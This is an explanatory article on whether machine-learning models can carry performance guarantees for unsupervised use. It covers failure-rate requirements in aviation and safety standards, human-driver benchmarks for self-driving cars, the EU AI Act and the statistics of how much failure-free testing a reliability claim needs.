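# Performance guarantees for machine-learning models used without supervision

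## What a performance guarantee is

A performance guarantee for a machine-learning model is a claim that the model's failure rate stays below a stated level, under stated conditions, with stated confidence. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The question of a guarantee arises when someone wants to use such a model unsupervised, meaning that no person checks each output before it takes effect. (This is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", a family of training methods that use unlabelled data.) Engineers have worked to requirements of this kind for decades in aircraft, reactors and telephone exchanges. Whether machine learning can meet them is disputed.

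Vincent Carchidi, in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, defines a performance guarantee as reliability sufficient to deploy a model without regular human intervention or oversight, and consistent with the purpose the company markets it for. What a company owes its customers therefore depends on its marketing. A company that sells a chatbot as a general-purpose assistant owes them an expected level of performance on whatever task they set, but it owes them very little if it sells the same chatbot as a toy for writing limericks. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, later added real-world conditions to the definition and split it into accuracy and consistency. Accuracy means that the outputs are right for the application, and consistency means that the same input yields the same output every time. Consistency alone is not enough, since a program can return the same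 wrong answer every time, but it is still useful because an engineer can find and isolate a fault that repeats.

Carchidi, an analyst of the defence industry, criticises industry more than the technology. He holds that companies have lowered their standard for releasing models since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outdid earlier methods at labelling images, and that the decline sped up after 2022. In his most telling example, Meta released Galactica, a language model for summarising scientific texts, in November 2022 and quickly withdrew it because it made things up. Two weeks after Galactica's release, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. In October 2022, the month before both releases, Don Monroe wrote in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that deep learning (the use of neural networks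 with many layers) lacks the performance guarantees "customary in computer science".

The episode shows that users will put up with errors. It is weaker evidence that a standard fell, because most people started using ChatGPT for tasks for which nobody had ever demanded a guarantee. Carchidi himself notes that language models are still largely absent from safety-critical work, where a failure can injure people or damage the environment.

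### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) restates an older and stricter definition from reliability engineering, in which reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a set length of time in a set range of conditions. Someone has to decide what counts as a failure, which conditions apply, what failure rate is acceptable and how long the claim lasts. The claim also needs a confidence level, because testers see only a sample of a model's behaviour. A buyer will also want to know what happens if the claim turns out to be false.

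A hypothetical firm buys a model that reads suppliers' invoices and sends the amounts straight to the payment system. The seller advertises the model as "98% accurate".

The 98% accuracy figure could refer to individual fields or to whole invoices. Suppose each invoice has ten fields and the figure refers to fields. If errors occur independently, the chance that all ten fields are correct is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so roughly 18% of invoices contain at least one error. If the errors are concentrated in a few bad scans, the share could be as low as 2%. The figure also treats a misspelt street name, which costs nothing, the same as a misplaced decimal point, which results in a supplier being paid ten times too much.

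The advertisement also omits the operating conditions. The seller may have tested the model on typed invoices in English, while a third of the firm's suppliers send photographs of handwritten ones. The 98% is the accuracy on a test sample, and the model's true accuracy may differ. If the model got 98 invoices right out of 100, its true error rate could be as high as 6.2%, at 95% confidence. If it got 9,800 right out of 10,000, the upper limit would be about 2.25%. The buyer cannot tell from the advertisement how many invoices the seller tested, whether the accuracy will hold after the next software update, or who covers the loss when money goes to the wrong place.

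The full claim might be that the model sends a wrong amount for fewer than one in 1,000 typed English invoices from existing suppliers, at 95% confidence. The claim would last twelve months or until the seller changed the model, whichever came first. The seller would reimburse wrong payments, and the firm would go back to checking by hand if its monthly sample contained more than an agreed number of errors. This promise is far narrower than "98% accurate", but evidence could contradict it.

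If a company doesn't specify the last part, a court may decide it. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about refunds on bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages, as Rabanser and colleagues recount.

For AI agents, which use a language model to take actions through software tools over several steps, it is unclear whether anyone can yet specify the other parts either. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and people can disagree about whether it failed. It may also meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed mix of tasks for calculating a failure rate. The software and data around it keep changing too. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer measures of behaviour as a working substitute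 for the classical probability, and they say a formal account of failures and conditions is still needed. A seller can also narrow the product, and could at least write a guarantee for an agent that only rebooks flights on one airline's system.

### What a test score rests on

Developers usually hold back some examples from training, called the test set, and run the finished model on them. The share it gets right is its average accuracy. This average doesn't show how serious the failures are or whether users can predict them. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, and the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. They also contrast an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance on every task. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first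 agent's users can learn which tasks not to give it.

A bound such as the 6.2% above comes with a confidence level. A 95% confidence level means that if testers drew many fresh samples and computed a bound from each in the same way, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. Because the level describes the procedure, it does not mean this particular model has a 95% chance of being good enough. It also differs from the confidence score that some models attach to their own answers.

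This arithmetic assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the test cases with later cases would not change the statistics. If the firm shuffles last year's invoices, tests the model on half and uses it on the other half, the assumption holds. If it tests on last year's invoices and uses the model on next year's, the assumption holds only if nothing relevant has changed. A difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use is called distribution shift, and under an unknown shift the old bound no longer applies. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* accordingly calls for evidence of performance that covers distributional assumptions and limitations.

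A small change in the conditions a model operates in can be enough to make it perform much worse. The National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error. The drone beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions beat it easily on a slightly altered track.

In *Deep Learning*, Gary Marcus (2018) describes a starker case from his experiments in the 1990s. He trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks worked on the even numbers they had seen and on some they had not, but failed on every odd number. For example, one returned 14 when given 15. In binary, the two numbers differ only in the last digit, which was 0 in every training example. A test set of even numbers would not have revealed this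 failure.

Ordinary software has a version of the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for predicting it in one environment from tests in another. They also distinguished achieving a level of reliability from validating it, which means gathering evidence that the system meets its stated requirement. A program may be reliable enough without anyone being able to know it. An engineer who has seen a steel beam carry ten tonnes can infer that it will carry nine. Software allows no such inference because it fails on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress, so a program may fail on a case that lies between two it has passed.

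### Ways to state a requirement

The right unit for a failure rate depends on how the system does harm. Littlewood and Strigini give four common choices and stress that there are others, such as the mean time between failures.

| Measure | What it limits | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of failures | Failures per hour (or per mile) | A system in continuous control of something dangerous |
| Probability of failure on demand | The chance of failing when called upon | An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor |
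| Survival of a mission | The chance of any failure before the job ends | A task with a natural length, such as a flight |
| Availability | The share of time out of service | An airline reservation system or a telephone switch |

Choosing a measure for a guarantee takes judgement. Flight-control computers are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a limit on failures per flight describes the risk better than a limit per hour. In air traffic control, total downtime can be misleading because a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones. Some kinds of wrong output are worse than either pattern of outages.

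Converting a figure from one unit to another requires knowing how often people use the system. Suppose two systems each have a one-in-10,000 probability of failure on demand. On average, a shutdown system that has to act once a year would fail once in 10,000 years, while an invoice reader that handles 10,000 invoices a month would fail once a month. Ideally, engineers set the required figure by estimating how often a computer failure would lead to an accident in the plant or aircraft around it.

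### When a person checks the work

Whether a success rate is high enough can depend on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

If a model gets ten out of 100 pieces of work wrong, and a reviewer reads them all and catches nine of the errors, only one gets through. The model is worth using as long as checking its work takes less effort than doing the work, which helps explain why programmers adopted AI coding tools long before those tools were dependable. Without the reviewer, all ten errors take effect, so the error rate of the whole arrangement is the same as the model's.

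Errors are a bigger problem when operators cannot predict them. If operators knew in advance which tasks the agent would get wrong, they could send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest alone. A model that can detect its own hard cases can sort them by abstention, which means declining to answer so that the case goes to a person or a fallback.

However, a reviewer may not always catch errors at the same rate. The National Academies committee notes that human controllers can lose track of a situation and miss signs of danger. If the reviewer in the example grew bored and caught only five errors in ten instead of nine, five times as many would get through, even if the model stayed the same.

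### Whether machine learning can give guarantees

Cases like the odd numbers led Marcus to a general doubt about engineering with deep learning. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to build systems that work in limited circumstances, but "quite difficult to guarantee that they will work in alternative circumstances" with data unlike the training data. He also cited the researcher Léon Bottou, who argued that aircraft designers build complex machines from simpler parts with sound guarantees, while machine learning has no comparable parts.

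Carchidi disagrees with Marcus about a fair amount but shares this doubt. He thinks the problem probably has no solution within machine learning, and wants hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules and logic. He points out that a classical planning program solved every puzzle in a test on which an OpenAI model made mistakes. But he acknowledges that such programs give guarantees only in narrow, well-defined domains. No one yet knows whether a hybrid could keep those guarantees while handling as wide a range of tasks as neural networks do, and he accepts that the research may fail.

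Other people expect models to become more reliable as they become more capable. This is true at the limit, since a model that never errs is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from that limit. In their tests of 15 models released between 2024 and 2026, reliability improved much less than accuracy did. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, predicted that hallucinations, the fabrications of language models, would largely disappear by 2025. They did not, but this doesn't necessarily mean he was wrong about the trend. Carchidi's claim that current research shows no sign of heading towards the reliability required is also an extrapolation.

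Developers can also accept an error-prone model and make the system around it reliable, using a person, a rule or another program to stop errors from spreading. Carchidi objects that an unreliable component endangers everything connected to it, and that isolating it until its outputs no longer matter defeats the purpose of using it. This seems too quick, because there are many intermediate cases in which the outputs matter and something checks them. But the checks also need evidence that they work. Duplicating components makes hardware more dependable, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that the usual calculations leave out design faults, which identical copies share. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) likewise describes industrial pipelines of separately designed modules as having no formal guarantees on their overall behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets a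 stricter condition, that above some level of risk developers should have to demonstrate safety with more than experimental tests.

Under the least demanding standard, a machine only has to do better than the people it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, arguing that human surgery fails often enough that a moderately dependable robot would in many cases lower the risk. To use this standard, someone has to measure how often people fail on the same cases, under the same definition of failure. The standard also does not settle who bears the risk while the machine is still improving. Carchidi cites Mary Cummings, a defence analyst, who objects that the public bears the brunt of the testing in trials of self-driving cars.

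## How reliable is reliable enough

People usually decide whether a machine is reliable enough by setting a maximum failure rate, comparing it with humans, or weighing the cost of its failures against the cost of checking. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces may still fail far more often than an aviation regulator would allow. One that meets neither of those standards may still cost less to leave alone than to check.

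### Fixed failure rates

Aviation regulators tie the permitted failure rate to the harm that a failure would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, sets these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
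| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that such hazards should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically because of its systems, called catastrophic failure conditions.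 It divided the total equally among them, which limited each to less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. The limit therefore rests on a rough estimate of how safe flying already was and an assumed, round number of failure conditions. The FAA has kept it because aircraft safety in service remains acceptable.

At this limit, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of suffering even one such failure. The fleet would fly 100 million hours in total, or about nine hours a day per aircraft. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would suffer ten catastrophic failures on average. The limit for one condition therefore has to be much lower than the rate passengers would tolerate for the whole aircraft.

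A calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough for certification. With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability of that failure. It also rejects that calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The FAA doesn't apply these limits to some equipment for evacuating the cabin, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probabilities. Instead, it requires specific design features or demonstrations of reliability. An AI agent that accepts open-ended requests poses a similar problem. A regulator who couldn't list the agent's operating conditions could still require a spending limit or a way to undo each action.

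Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest, and each level has two ranges for how often a system may fail. The first covers systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as a smoke alarm in a house. The second covers systems that act more often or control something continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives furnace burners and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples of this second kind. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces both ranges from the 2010 edition of the standard, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the same values.

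| Level | Acts once a year or less: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). A system in continuous control at the upper limit of SIL 4 would fail about once in 11,400 years, nearly the same rate as the shutdown system described earlier (once in 10,000 years).

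Secondary sources often confuse the on-demand and hourly columns. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the on-demand ranges under the heading "per hour", but a system with 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour would fail dangerously about every 14 months. Rabanser and colleagues, who draw on these targets in their work on AI agents, give SIL 4 as a probability below 10⁻⁵. That is ten times stricter than the on-demand limit. Read as an hourly rate, it is a thousand times looser than the hourly limit.

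The hourly scale is very demanding for a model in constant use. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. For a model that controls a furnace burner and makes one decision a second, that is one failure in 360 million decisions. The model might not have to achieve this alone. Intertek points out that in oil and gas plants, other layers of protection can reduce the reliability required of any one safety function.

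Engineers disagree about whether a failure rate means anything for software. They can estimate hardware's failure rate from the corrosion and fatigue of its parts, but software does not wear out. Daniels and Tudor argue that software should be treated differently from other components, and that the reliability figure mechanical engineers ask for is, for software, either 1 or 0. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, likewise does not assign software a failure rate based on how carefully its developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ requirement excludes software faults, so an aircraft can meet it while running software whose failure rate nobody has calculated. For complex systems, the FAA relies partly on evidence about how developers designed and checked them.

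Daniels and Tudor criticise a 2016 paper by Ladkin and Littlewood, who reply that a program may fail every time the same circumstances recur, but the failures are random to the user because nobody knows when those circumstances will recur. Littlewood and Strigini add that exempting software from numerical requirements is unreasonable when engineers treat the other risks numerically.

Their reply is stronger for machine learning than for ordinary software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) points out that a learned component's behaviour comes essentially from data rather than instructions. A reviewer can trace an instruction back to a requirement, but a neural network that recognises pedestrians has no line of code that defines a pedestrian. Because regulators have less to inspect, they need a measured failure rate more. Whether testing could ever show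 a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ is a separate question.

### Comparison with people

Britain has chosen a human benchmark for self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be written to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Nobody can authorise a self-driving vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

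A machine that is safer than the average driver can still increase crashes if it replaces only careful drivers. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 11 crashes per million. The average is two crashes per million miles. If a machine that has 1.5 takes over a random mix of journeys, crashes on those journeys fall by a quarter, but if only careful drivers buy it, crashes on their journeys rise by half.

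The average driver is the right comparison for predicting the total number of crashes, provided that the machine replaces a typical mix of drivers. The attentive driver matters more to someone who drives well and is deciding whether to let the machine drive. The machine could also be compared with an expert, and the phrase "careful and competent driver" can describe quite different people. According to the UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment that defines such a driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

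The consultation opened in June 2026 with a draft of the principles. The government proposes a standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers, which it considers higher than the average because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines with such capabilities. Industry respondents answered that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured. The government also worries that a stricter standard would delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. This argument has some force if the cars replace average drivers, but it would be wrong in the example above if only careful drivers bought the machine with 1.5 crashes per million miles.

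The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has drafted an international regulation with nearly the same benchmark. It would require vehicles to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would also need a system for managing safety, an evaluation of their test methods and a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. On 17 June 2026 the UK government still described the regulation as a draft and expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

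Nobody has measured how safely the careful and competent driver drives, so this human benchmark does not yet provide a number. In six public workshops for the UK government, participants described such a driver by behaviour rather than by crash statistics. The ten principles in the British draft also describe behaviour, such as keeping control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, and set no numerical target. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports this approach on behalf of the technology industry, though it asks for more guidance on how the principles will work. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*.

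In response to the measurement problem, the government argues that examiners can test a car's behaviour before it goes on sale. A set of competencies for automated vehicles is already based on British driving examiners' methods. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers.

Passing a driving test is weaker evidence of general competence for a machine than for a person. An examiner can assume that a learner who copes with a busy junction also knows what a school bus is. A self-driving car may handle the junction perfectly but respond wrongly to the bus. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or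 stop for school buses. American regulators are nevertheless planning their own behavioural tests, partly so that manufacturers can know for certain whether a vehicle passes.

Beyond the entry test, Britain's transport secretary must assess the fleet's performance every year. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* reports that the draft requires any comparison with human drivers to use data from comparable places and circumstances that are sufficiently representative of Great Britain. Self-driving vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, since a fleet could otherwise lower total deaths while killing more cyclists.

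### Weighing failures against checks

For ordinary business uses, the simplest rule is to stop checking when the probability of failure times the cost of a failure is less than the cost of a check. If a check costs $2 and a failure costs $500, the threshold is a failure rate of 2/500, or 0.4%. A model that fails in 0.1% of cases costs $0.50 a case in failures, so the firm saves $1.50 a case by leaving it unsupervised.

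The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only half, it prevents half the loss for the same $2, so the threshold doubles to 0.8%. Unsupervised use therefore looks better when the reviewer is poor, even though the model is no more reliable.

Now suppose that once in 100,000 cases the model makes a different mistake, which costs $5 million. This adds $50 to the average cost of a case, bringing the expected loss without a check to $50.50. A $2 check that catches these mistakes is clearly worth buying. Skipping the check would be cheaper only if the expensive mistake were rarer than about one in 3.3 million cases.

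A firm could easily miss this, because there is a 90% chance that the expensive mistake never occurs in a trial of 10,000 cases. The firm would then see only the $500 failures, calculate a cost of $0.50 a case and drop the check.

Rabanser and colleagues use a similar formula for AI agents, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity of the violation. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. But their severity scale can also understate catastrophic harm, since it counts a high-severity violation only four times as much as a low-severity one. In the earlier example, the worst failure does 10,000 times as much harm as the ordinary one.

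One remedy is to limit the damage rather than the failure rate. If the payment system refuses unsupervised payments above $10,000, and this caps the loss from the rare mistake at that amount, the mistake adds only $0.10 per case. That brings the total to $0.60 and makes unsupervised use worthwhile again with the same model. The firm could also set the threshold case by case. With a failure rate of 0.1% and a $2 check, it should check any case in which a failure would cost more than $2,000. Caps work well for payments, which have a natural upper limit, but they are harder to design for a car or a surgical robot.

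The cost rule also does not account for who pays. A firm with only $100,000 to lose would go bankrupt before paying out $5 million, so its expected loss from the rare mistake is $1 a case instead of $50. Its total expected loss is then $1.50 a case, less than the $2 check, so it will rationally leave the model unsupervised while other people bear most of the risk. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer that expected to pay the full loss would charge about $50 a case for the rare mistake alone. But the insurer would need to know how often the mistake happens, and with a new model it may have little more evidence than the firm.

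### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act adopts none of these three standards. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit, and safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

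Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, maximum failure rate or confidence level. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. They must also make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups and other redundancy for this purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

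The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's word "appropriate" arguably leaves a provider free to choose a level that its product already meets, though no single number could suit both a recruitment tool and a lift, and technical standards can set more specific requirements for each. The duty to publish an accuracy figure may prove more useful than the word "appropriate", because a buyer can test the figure. But Article 15 does not require the provider to say how many cases the figure is based on, so the buyer may face the same uncertainty as the firm that bought the "98% accurate" invoice reader.

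## What failure-free testing can and cannot prove

Failure-free testing cannot show that a model's failure rate is zero. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Such testing does put an upper limit on the failure rate, but lowering that limit takes many more tests.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of cases and the cases are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough tests that a model failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives:

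n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Halving the claimed failure rate therefore doubles the number of tests required.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |
| One in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours | About 4.7 billion hours |

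The seller would have to check 2,995 invoices and find no wrong amounts to support the claim that the invoice reader sends a wrong amount for fewer than one invoice in 1,000. The bottom row shows the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. A single system would need about 342,000 years to complete the test for that limit.

The right-hand column applies only if the testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests, see one failure and then extend the total to 4,740. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 tests or one in 4,740, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

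Good models can also fail this test. A model that fails once in 3,000 cases has a third of the failure rate that the 0.1% claim allows, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 cases. A seller who wants to promise a failure rate of at most 0.1% needs either a model with a much lower rate or the money for a larger test that allows some failures.

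### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it using the test results. They represented complete ignorance by treating all failure rates as equally likely. For such an observer, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a one-in-11 chance of lasting another 10,000. The observer would have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

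They admitted that this starting point is unrealistic, since people who build software usually have some reason to trust it. So they also worked out what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

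Developers usually fix the faults they find, but the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. After the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate had reached 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing had produced less than a fourfold improvement. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

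A fix also weakens the evidence gathered before it. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, but most models of this process assume that every repair works or that bad repairs average out. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as it was before, testers have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

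Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first treated a program as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Butler and Finelli then fitted a trend to data on the removal of bugs from six experimental programs. If the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

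Another possible approach is to model a system's internal structure. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails in about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Engineers could then support this claim by testing each version separately against a much lower reliability target.

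However, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they are not, the probability of a system failure in any hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot rule out rarer joint failures in a feasible time. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers who watched for 100 years would probably never see it. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up trying to confirm the original one by experiment.

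These limits matter for uses in which a failure can kill someone. They don't prevent a guarantee that the failure rate is below 1% or 0.1%, which takes hundreds or thousands of tests.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

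The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if nobody dies. If deaths occur independently, a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate rather than just set an upper bound on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which is (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

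Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is even harder when the difference is small. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need 11 billion miles if the cars were 20% safer, and 215 billion if they were only 5% safer.

Less serious events are easier to test for because they are more common. The cars could show that they match the rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, and the rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without one. These tests are practical, but even if a car rarely crashes, an unusually high share of its crashes could be fatal.

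### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the test cases are representative of later use, that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that whoever judges the results recognises every failure. A frequently updated language model can break all four assumptions.

Test questions for a language model are unlikely to match what its users later ask, especially if updates add features that attract new kinds of request. If testers left out a kind of request that makes up 5% of real use, a failure-free test provides no evidence about how the model handles it. The model could fail on every such request, which would make its overall failure rate at least 5% however many tests it had passed.

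Whether tests are independent depends on how testers write the questions. Suppose they write 300 questions and reword each one ten times to make 3,000. If the model always gets all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 tests contain only as much information as 300. Passing them all then supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, not 0.1%.

Even slight correlations between successive runs can significantly affect the conclusions drawn from testing, according to earlier work cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). In the analysis in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), consecutive failures require more additional testing than scattered ones. This is relevant to AI agents because an early mistake can cause several later ones.

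Failures are easier to judge when a program has one correct output, such as the amount on an invoice. For an essay or a medical answer, the developer has to rely on experts or another model as the judge, and either may miss errors. If the judge misses half of all failures, 2,995 tests with no recorded failure show only that the true rate is below 0.2%. If the judge instead wrongly fails one correct answer in 1,000, even a perfect model has only a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests.

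Each update breaks the remaining assumption, that the system doesn't change. The developer may retrain the model, rewrite the instructions it receives with every request, or change the tools it uses. Littlewood and Strigini's argument about bug fixes applies to all of these changes, and perhaps more strongly to retraining. An engineer who changes one line of ordinary code can look up which other parts of the program use it, but retraining can alter millions of numerical settings at once, and nobody can list the behaviours that depend on each one.

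Testing every new version from scratch is possible for modest claims. If a person takes two minutes to check each answer, a 0.1% claim requires about 100 hours of work per update, which many firms could manage once a month. A 0.01% claim requires about 1,000 hours, so weekly updates would keep 25 people checking answers full-time. A customer could instead insist on a frozen version of the model. The old evidence would remain valid, but the customer would keep any faults that later versions correct.

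### Faster tests and simulation

Running tests faster than real time helps most when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli again took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours and assumed that each test took a tenth of a second. Finding a failure would take over a million years on average if the system handled ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it handled one a month. A system that handles fewer inputs needs fewer tests because it can have a higher failure rate per input and still meet the same hourly limit. They warned that systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and that someone still has to decide whether each answer is right.

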